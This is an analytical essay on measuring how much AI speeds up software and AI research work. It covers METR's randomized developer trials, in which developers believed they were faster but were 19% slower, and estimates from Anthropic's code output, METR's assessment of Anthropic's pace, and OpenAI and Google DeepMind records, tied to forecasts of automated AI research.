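People who estimate how much AI helps them have to guess how long their work would have taken without it. A randomized trial can measure this instead, by randomly choosing which tasks people do with AI. METR ran such a trial in early 2025 and asked the participants how much they thought AI had helped. They believed it had cut the time they needed by 20%, but they took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI.

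The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, mostly using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown isn't an estimate of how AI affects programmers in late 2026. It matters for the thought experiment because few studies have compared people's impressions of AI's help with measured working times.

### How the trial worked

Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

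Each developer listed real tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. In total, the developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the average task took two hours.

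The developers defined their tasks before random assignment, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting the work into more pieces. Earlier trials that counted finished tasks or lines of code had this weakness.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. They gave these experts a detailed description of the trial and paid them more for greater accuracy. The table gives each group's average estimate, both as a change in time and as a speed multiplier.

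| | Change in time per task | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 1.6 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% | 1.6 |
| Developers' forecast before each task | −24% | 1.3 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought they took 80 minutes with it but actually took 119, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

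The developers were better placed to judge AI's effect on their speed than most survey respondents, because they had just done almost half of their tasks without AI. But no one did the same task both ways, so they still had to imagine how long each task would have taken the other way. METR asked each developer for one final estimate covering all the tasks, and some had finished their last task weeks before their exit interview.

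### How firm the slowdown is

Some tasks are harder than others, so Becker and colleagues used each developer's forecast as a measure of difficulty. They fitted the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

where AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, and a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

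The adjustment lowers the estimate a good deal. The average time was 34% longer with AI allowed, but by chance those tasks were also slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106 for the others. Dividing by the ratio of the two forecasts reduces the gap to about 22%, close to the 19% from the equation.

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also calculated a somewhat wider interval that accounts for the fact that they could have recruited different developers. Even the narrower interval starts at 2%, so the data are nearly compatible with AI having no effect on speed. But if AI had no effect, the developers would still have been wrong to think it saved them a fifth of their time. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that they overestimated how much AI helped than that AI slowed them down.

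The result doesn't seem to depend on how METR measured time. The developers reported their own hours, but on tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by reported hours. Among developers who finished every assigned task, it was 21%. Some tasks hadn't been through final review when the trial ended, but even extreme assumptions about the missing time only move the estimate to 14% or 23%.

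### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't tell for the other ten. The trial was too small to test each cause separately, so they call this part of the analysis speculative.

Three of the five likely causes concern the developers and their projects. The developers knew their code very well, and they slowed down more on the kinds of task they had the most experience with. The projects were large and old, and several developers said the AI made stray changes in other parts of the code. Much of what a contributor needs to know was also unwritten. One developer described a line that had to stay for compatibility with old data, but the model had no access to that information.

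Another cause was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and most said they often had to make major changes to the code they did accept. The last cause was over-optimism. Developers could have stopped using AI if they had noticed it was slowing them down, but they thought it was helping.

The screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen. Checking and cleaning up output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. Removing both from a task that took 119 minutes with AI leaves about 104 minutes, still slightly more than the 100 minutes without AI. By this rough calculation, checking and waiting account for most of the slowdown, though the recordings cover only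 some of the tasks and favor short ones.

Becker and colleagues found little sign that old models, an unfamiliar editor or cheating explained the slowdown. It was less clear whether practice with the AI tool mattered. The one developer listed as having more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that skill might make a large difference. After publication, a second developer said they had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. That developer was slower with AI, and including them makes the estimated speedup for experienced users roughly zero.

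It is also unclear whether the developers thought they were faster because the work felt easier. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have had good reason to, since less tiring work can be worth the extra time.

The developers' estimates of how much AI would help were far too high, but they ranked tasks fairly well by how much it would help. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the savings they expected shrank. They could also tell long tasks from short ones, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

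### The follow-up with late-2025 tools

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
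|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The range of 1.04 to 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues quote comes from the last two rows. Both intervals are consistent with no effect, and the one for the returning developers overlaps slightly with the one from the first trial, so it isn't certain from these numbers alone that AI had become more helpful. METR thinks it probably had, mostly because of what developers said in conversation.

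METR considers the estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another did none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

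Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI makes her 1.04 times as fast at them. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and about 19 with AI, so AI makes her about twice as fast overall. If she keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured speedup is only 1.04.

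A measured speedup overstates what AI is worth to a developer if it includes tasks she would never have done without AI. Developers in METR's trials knew they would have AI for about half of their tasks, so they probably chose a different mix of tasks than they would have chosen with AI for all of them or for none. This makes even a perfectly measured speedup hard to interpret.

Agents also made time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some had trouble saying how many hours they spent on each task. Some also said that the quality of their work, such as how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI.

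#### Changes to the design

METR is considering several replacement designs, each with a drawback. It could run short, intensive experiments and pay more, so that fewer developers refuse to work without AI. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing their tasks but make the work less realistic. Or it could assign each developer to work either with or without AI for all their tasks. Developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might decline to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect an effect.

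Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because METR has to pay for the extra hours that people need without it. A cheaper method is to study records of people working with AI. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. These estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent.

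These figures are much higher than the 1.04 to 1.22 from the second trial, but they cover only tasks that staff chose to do with Claude Code. They also rely on a language model's guess about working without AI instead of the developer's, so they don't solve the problem the trials were meant to solve.

### Other trials of AI assistance

Many trials have found that AI speeds people up. In the best-known early example, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to build a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as people type, were 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code the model learned from. It was also new code, so nobody already knew the project.

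Results from ordinary workplaces lie in between. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, where access to a coding assistant raised the number of tasks completed by about 26%. Less experienced developers gained more, which fits METR's finding that AI helps developers less when they have more expertise.

Researchers have taken part in several recent trials, though mostly on narrow parts of their work. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a small randomized study in which people tried to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning and social science papers by running the original code. Working with an AI agent more than halved the time this took. The true speedup was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit, while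 every session with AI finished.

Of the trials described here, this one is closest to AI research, which routinely involves getting someone else's code to run. But the person doing that knows what result to expect and doesn't have to decide what to test. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, compared teams on a related job, assessing whether studies in quantitative social science could be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams of humans alone.

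The largest experiment with researchers counted revisions to papers, a less direct measure of speed. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) sent AI-written feedback on recent papers to a random half of a sample covering more than 45,000 authors. Authors who received feedback posted 12.55% more revised versions in the following month, which is only about five extra revisions per thousand papers. Wang and colleagues couldn't detect an effect among more experienced authors. They sent the feedback in mid-2024, so this result also reflects old models.

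Working faster with AI can also leave people with a weaker understanding of their code, which a trial of single tasks misses. In a 2026 experiment with 69 students, researchers and professional developers, also cited in *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era*, the typical participant completed more than twice as much of a task with AI. But the median score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) similarly reports that people who used coding agents did better on the initial task but understood their code less well, and were no more accurate when they later had to extend it. They preferred the agents anyway. One of the researchers Owen interviewed had worried about this loss of understanding, which would matter most in long projects where each experiment builds on the last.

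#### Do people always overestimate?

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, found that positive effects were more common in studies of perceived productivity than in studies with objective measures. But the perceived and objective results come mostly from different studies of different people. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when the tools were better. Better tools may therefore explain some of the gap between them.

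To separate errors in people's impressions from real progress, a study has to collect impressions and measurements from the same people. METR knows of only one field experiment that did so, its own first trial. The Copilot trial also collected both, but for an artificial task, and its participants underestimated their gain instead of overestimating it. They estimated it at about 35%, while the measured gain was 56%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

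So it would be wrong to treat METR's factor of 1.5 as a standard correction for self-reports. The measured effects in the two trials were very different, but both groups thought AI had helped by roughly a quarter to a third, which suggests that people may report a moderate gain whatever the actual effect. If this is common, surveys would exaggerate small gains and understate large ones. Two trials are too few to establish it, and the wide range of answers in METR's 2026 survey shows that people do report large gains when they believe they have them.

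### What the trials imply about imagined colleagues

METR's first trial raises an objection to asking researchers about automated colleagues. If experienced developers can't tell whether a tool they have just used made them faster or slower, there is little reason to trust researchers' estimates of the effect of a workforce that doesn't exist.

The experts' predictions support this objection more strongly than the developers' own estimates do. Like Forethought's interviewees, the economists and machine-learning experts worked only from a description, and some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies. They overestimated the developers' speed with AI by a factor of about 1.9, even though a more accurate prediction would have earned them more money. If Forethought's interviewees overestimated by the same factor, their corrected median multiplier would be 1.7 instead of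 3.3.

That calculation shows how much such an error would matter, but there are reasons to doubt that the error carries over to the interviewees' answers. The error is also smaller than the disagreement among the interviewees, whose answers for the shortest spans ranged from 1.5 to 20. Dividing every answer by the same factor would not change the ratio between the highest and lowest.

#### Weak tools and familiar code

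One reply is that METR tested weak tools in a setting where AI had little to offer. This is a good reason not to apply the 19% slowdown to other work or later models, and Becker and colleagues say so. They expected more reliable AI to speed up even these developers, and the second trial gives weak evidence that it did.

The reply doesn't explain why the developers misjudged their tools. They knew their projects better than almost anyone, so they should have been unusually good at estimating how long a task would take without AI. Weak tools may still have made the error more likely, since a small slowdown is easy to mistake for a small speedup. A developer who finishes a 20-hour job in two hours won't think that AI slowed her down. The trial therefore casts the most doubt on reports of small speedups, such as the factor of 1.2 that AI 2027's forecasters heard in late 2024, and less on the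 claim that a workforce 900 times larger would speed up research at all. It doesn't show whether researchers can tell a threefold speedup from a tenfold one.

#### Time per task and research progress

Another reply is that the trial measured time on tasks of about two hours, not research progress, which also depends on compute and the choice of experiments. A slowdown for open-source developers therefore can't rule out a multiplier of 5 for an automated company. For the same reason, the halved reproduction times that Nadgir and colleagues reported can't support such a multiplier.

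This weakens the trial as evidence about the multiplier, but it doesn't make researchers' answers more trustworthy. Hours are easier to judge than research progress, because they can be measured with a clock and people already track them for other reasons. If developers misjudged their hours, it would be surprising if researchers more accurately judged how fast a whole field would advance.

#### When the AI's skill is given

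The most direct reply is that the developers overrated how good the AI was, while the researchers Forethought interviewed didn't have to judge that. The interviewers told them that each copy could do whatever the original employee could do. The researchers only had to work out what would hold such a workforce back, such as the time experiments take, and they know a lot about that from their own projects.

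This reply answers the simplest version of the objection. A researcher who wrongly believes that today's AI writes excellent code can still be right that a training run takes eight days. The reply also explains why a trial of better tools wouldn't settle the matter. Such a trial would show how well people judge those tools, which they don't have to do to answer the hypothetical.

The developers may have misjudged their own time as well as the AI's skill. They had to weigh the time AI saved against the time it added, and they may have noticed the code that appeared in seconds more than the minutes spent on prompts, checks and waiting. Someone who imagines 30 copies of every colleague has to make the same kind of estimate, and can more easily picture the copies finishing a month of coding in a day than queuing for chips or spending hours reviewing one another's work. Forethought's interviewers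 asked about bottlenecks before they asked for an overall estimate, which should have reduced the risk of overlooking such delays. AI 2027 asked friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the value of a company full of its best researchers without first asking them about bottlenecks.

The reply also fails where respondents have to judge quality, as when they guessed how much better AI workers would design experiments and gave answers from about 1.1 to 5. Nor does it defend surveys of current productivity, which ask respondents to estimate their own speedup, the same thing METR's developers got wrong. The trial therefore casts more doubt on Anthropic's fourfold figure than on Forethought's multipliers.

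None of the trials described here checked whether researchers can predict the effect of a change in labor or compute, which would be a fairer test of the thought experiment. Before a team doubles in size or receives ten times as many chips, its members could forecast how much sooner they would finish their current projects, and someone could later compare the forecasts with what happened.

### How forecasters responded

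In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimates of how much AI speeds up research before full automation. METR had published the first trial five months earlier. The trial also suggests a smaller speedup, but the timing alone doesn't show that the trial caused the change.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo treated the second trial's lower estimate, 1.04, as roughly a lower bound on how much AI was speeding up coding. His median estimate, which also drew on Anthropic's staff survey, was 2.

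If his simple model started from an uplift of 1.04 instead of 2, the Automated Coder would arrive after about 44 months instead of 21. The first trial's result can't go into the formula, because an uplift of 0.84 makes uplift minus one negative, and each doubling would make it more negative.

The data don't quite support calling 1.04 a lower bound, because it is a central estimate whose confidence interval corresponds to speeds between 0.92 and 1.18. Kokotajlo's reading depends on METR's judgment that the missing developers and tasks would have raised the figure. That judgment is well supported by what the developers told METR, and by August 2026 the tools were also better than those in the trial. But neither fact shows how far above 1.04 the true value was, so raising the estimate to 2 relies mainly on the kind of self-report that the first trial called into question.

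## Output records and the measured pace of progress at AI companies

AI companies keep records of how much code their staff write and how well each new model scores on tests. In 2026, Anthropic published figures on its staff's code and let METR examine how fast its models were improving. Estimating a speedup from such records still requires assumptions, such as how much an extra line of code is worth, but it doesn't require anyone to guess how long last month's work would have taken without AI.

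### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day into its codebase as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note, Kwa estimated the serial labor acceleration this implies. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so he starts with a Cobb-Douglas function that has code and all other work as its inputs:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

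Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and assumes that AI helps only with coding. Research output per person then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The result depends heavily on β. If coding used to take a third of the time, the factor is exactly 2, and if it took 60%, the factor is 3.5. So the estimate still relies on people's impressions, but only of how much of their time they used to spend coding.

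It hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and running experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case and lower when it is harder to substitute one kind of work for the other. Kwa tried a range of values, assuming that researchers divide their time sensibly.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labor acceleration |
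|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

If code is of little use without other work, researchers shift time away from coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made each hour of coding vastly more productive. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup per hour explains the same output. These effects almost cancel, so the implied speedup of research overall is similar in both cases.

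They cancel this closely only because code output happened to rise eightfold. The implied labor acceleration barely depends on the elasticity when output rises by a factor near e², or about 7.4. If code output had risen thirtyfold, elasticities of 0.5 and 2 would imply labor accelerations of 3.5 and 8.5, and the record would constrain the estimate much less.

The recorded eightfold rise in code output, if the extra code is useful, also counts against the strictest form of Amdahl's law within a researcher's job. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work that AI didn't help with, researchers could at most double their code output.

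#### What could bring the estimate below 2

Kwa considers whether AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. With plausible assumptions about the difference, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Three other problems could lower it further.

The first is wordy code. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who could be compared wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase in output is 4.4-fold, and the estimate drops to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of two. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. He has the impression that the newer models aren't much wordier.

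Researchers may also be producing code of little value. Kwa's model already assumes that each extra piece of code is worth less than the last, so this matters only if the value drops faster than the model assumes. Researchers may also spend their time badly, for instance because coding with AI is fun. The model treats a shift of time towards coding as a sign that coding has become more valuable, so it would count time spent coding for fun as research.

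AI probably helps with work other than coding too. If it made that other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Kwa then applies the formula from Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, in which labor has an exponent of 0.55, and gets a pace 1.77 times as fast. He calls this the speedup of research and development as a whole, but in Greenblatt's terms it is the speedup of software progress. With a third of overall progress coming from training compute, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling the pace of overall progress.

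### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Code is an input to research, so it would be better to measure progress directly, which METR tried to do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between mid-August and late October, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It had scores for unreleased models but, Brinsa reports, neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

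METR's main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results on many benchmarks into one score for each model, so it can be used to compare models tested on different benchmarks. If scores have been rising by a steady number of points per year and that number doubles, progress counts as twice as fast.

| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
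|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

The earlier trend runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic moved at 1.9 times that pace in the following year, making roughly two years' worth of progress. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

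These figures describe overall AI progress, because better algorithms and bigger training runs both raise scores. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which leaves software progress as the explanation. Under Greenblatt's split between software and compute, software progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress while training compute grows as before.

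The measure has its own weaknesses. The index covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR is unsure how closely scores track ability at messier work. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on a growing number of the benchmarks. Comparing two slopes relies on the unproven assumption that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down.

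#### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It is substantially uncertain about this and thinks other factors influenced the pickup in late 2025. In an Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR found no bottleneck, such as a lack of compute or data, holding progress back. METR also understood that AI could not yet, on its own, contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

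Readers can't check the 80%, because it rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The company told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful, since they come closest to the software progress in AI 2027's multiplier.

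Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Shifting chips towards capabilities research would also speed up progress, independently of AI labor. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR also had the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a pace of 1.97. The public version put the effect of AI below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

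### From twice the pace to a labor speedup

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's two estimates that AI alone was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, that is close to 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 is 1.74). They estimate that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

They kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that reached a speedup of 1.7 by November 2026. In the median remaining run, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the runs that reached 1.7 tended to show AI's help growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months. A simpler method, extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line, gave July or September 2027.

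The filtered forecast deserves less trust than the straight line. In August, a speedup of 1.7 by November was very unlikely under the team's model, so the filter discards nearly all of the model's runs. The remaining runs may have matched the one measured number for the wrong reasons. The team looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence, asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She reasons in three steps:

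1. If better software alone doubles overall progress, software progress must be more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup, she uses 2 to 3.
2. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Keeping up the new pace takes ever more labor, so after several months the necessary speedup is higher still, maybe around 10.

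Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a speedup of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. But the last step of her calculation is the least certain, and she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. Under Greenblatt's formula, which omits that step, a labor acceleration of only 5.3 is enough to double the pace of overall progress, and a twelvefold acceleration almost triples it. If staff were twelve times as fast, either improvements had become much harder to find or METR's central estimate was too low. But the staff may have overestimated their speedup, as they probably had in the spring.

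### Other explanations for the acceleration

In the best sceptical reply, nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a collection of short forum comments begun in 2024) that the public Epoch index had already bent upwards once, in 2024. Its slope roughly doubled around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such bend in 2024 but showed one of about the same size in late 2025.

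Nobody credited the 2024 acceleration to AI assistance, because coding agents weren't good enough yet. If AI assistance had since doubled the pace again, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. But each company seems to have sped up only once, so Anthropic's acceleration might come from the same change in training methods, made a year later.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't show whether a better training method contributed, since a company can adopt one without adding chips any faster. METR's attribution is consistent with that possibility, because METR thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025 and gives AI most of the credit only for the current pace. But two straight lines fitted to one index can't separate the effect of a new method from that of AI assistance that arrived a few months later. The evidence that might separate them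 is in the redacted material.

Others doubted the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading, and including them raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raises the ratio to 1.69.

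dprkay's own guess is that progress had recently reached about twice the old pace but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. The comment also lists reasons for caution. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another researcher favored an explanation that Anthropic redacted, apart from the fact that it wasn't AI. And the error bars are so wide that the bend could partly be noise.

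These replies show that the published data fit an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 about as well as one of perhaps 1.3 combined with hiring and better training methods. They don't show that AI's contribution is small, but anyone who uses 1.7 is relying on METR's judgment of evidence that few people have seen.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In November, OpenAI released a different kind of record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the company's measurements of *perplexity*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since February it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

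This can't be read as a sevenfold progress multiplier, because larger training runs also lower perplexity and nobody has ruled them out as the cause here. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that requires no AI labor. OpenAI had failed to scale up this first stage of training for about two years. When it fixed the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described the model from that month as two years of research coming to fruition.

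Perplexity also doesn't capture a large part of what companies work on. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Perplexity therefore can't be used to test nostalgebraist's explanation for Anthropic, which is about that stage.

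Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

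This is a reason for caution about Kwa's method, because it shows that AI can write most of a company's code without any visible change in the pace of progress. Google DeepMind may have used weaker agents or used them less, or its index may respond more slowly than Anthropic's. A company of its size may also have other bottlenecks.

But in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements don't strictly conflict. AI could have begun to help more in the weeks between them, or it could contribute a great deal to each new model while progress stays on trend because improvements are getting harder to find. Still, an executive's remark is weaker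 evidence than an index, even one that only the company can see.

### Measured and reported speedups compared

The next table puts the estimates for Anthropic on the same two scales. Figures in italics come from Greenblatt's formula with his preferred exponents.

| Estimate | Period | Labor acceleration | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess | Spring 2026 | 1.55 | *1.2* |
| Anthropic's staff survey | Spring 2026 | 4 | *1.75* |
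| Kwa, from code output | April to June 2026 | 2.8 | *1.5* |
| Lifland and colleagues, from METR's assessment | Autumn 2026 | *3.7* | 1.7 |
| Informal staff reports | Autumn 2026 | 12 | *2.9* |

The spring estimate from code output falls between the staff's answer and Greenblatt's. It is somewhat above the 1.4 to 2 that respondents in METR's survey reported for the value of their work, though most of them worked elsewhere with weaker tools. So the records are some evidence that Anthropic's staff exaggerated, but by less than Greenblatt thought.

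The figures of 2.8 and 3.7 don't match. Either labor had sped up by more than 2.8 times when METR made its assessment, or Greenblatt's formula gives labor too little weight. With his higher exponent of 0.7, the two estimates would agree.

The difference in dates alone could explain the gap. Code output per person rose by 38% between the first and second quarters. If it kept growing at that rate, it would have reached nearly 14 times the old level by mid-October. The square root of that is 3.7, though the exact agreement is luck. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is right and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, Greenblatt's formula gives a labor acceleration of 1.7 to 8. The table's 2.8, 3.7 and 4 fall within the formula's range, while Greenblatt's 1.55 is slightly below it and the staff's informal 12 is above it.

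The measured pace is more informative about some of the answers to the original thought experiment. Researcher 1 in Forethought's interviews gave the automated company a multiplier of only 1.5 over three years of progress. If AI was already making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast while people still directed the research, that answer was too low. The other four researchers' multipliers for the shortest span, which ranged from 3 to 20, remain possible.

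### Why a match would not test the thought experiment

For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, software progress must be 2.05 times as fast. If better data confirmed that Anthropic's staff worked 3.7 times as fast and that software progress reached that rate as a result, forecasters would have one firm point on the curve that links labor to progress, but many different curves could pass through that point.

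By the square-root rule for parallel work, the workforce in Forethought's scenario is equivalent to a serial speedup of about 160 times. The table shows four production functions, each fitted to the same measured point and extended to that speedup. A more negative ρ means that labor substitutes less well for scarce compute.

| ρ | Software progress at 3.7 times the labor speed | At 160 times |
|---|---|---|
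| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.05 | 16 |
| −0.15 | 2.05 | 11 |
| −0.4 | 2.05 | 6.7 |
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 2.05 | 3.3 |

The measurement would fit all four rows exactly, yet their forecasts for the automated company differ by a factor of five. Distinguishing the four functions would require a much larger increase in labor, with compute growing no faster than before. Even a second measurement at ten times the usual labor speed would help little, because the four functions would then predict software progress between 2.7 and 3.5 times as fast, and that difference is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's current estimate.

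In 2026 AI mostly sped up coding and running experiments, while people chose what to work on. The workers in the thought experiment also choose what to work on. If better choices of experiments can make up for scarce compute, as Kokotajlo and Lifland believe, progress could be much faster than the top row of the table indicates, and records of today's coding agents would not have shown this in advance.
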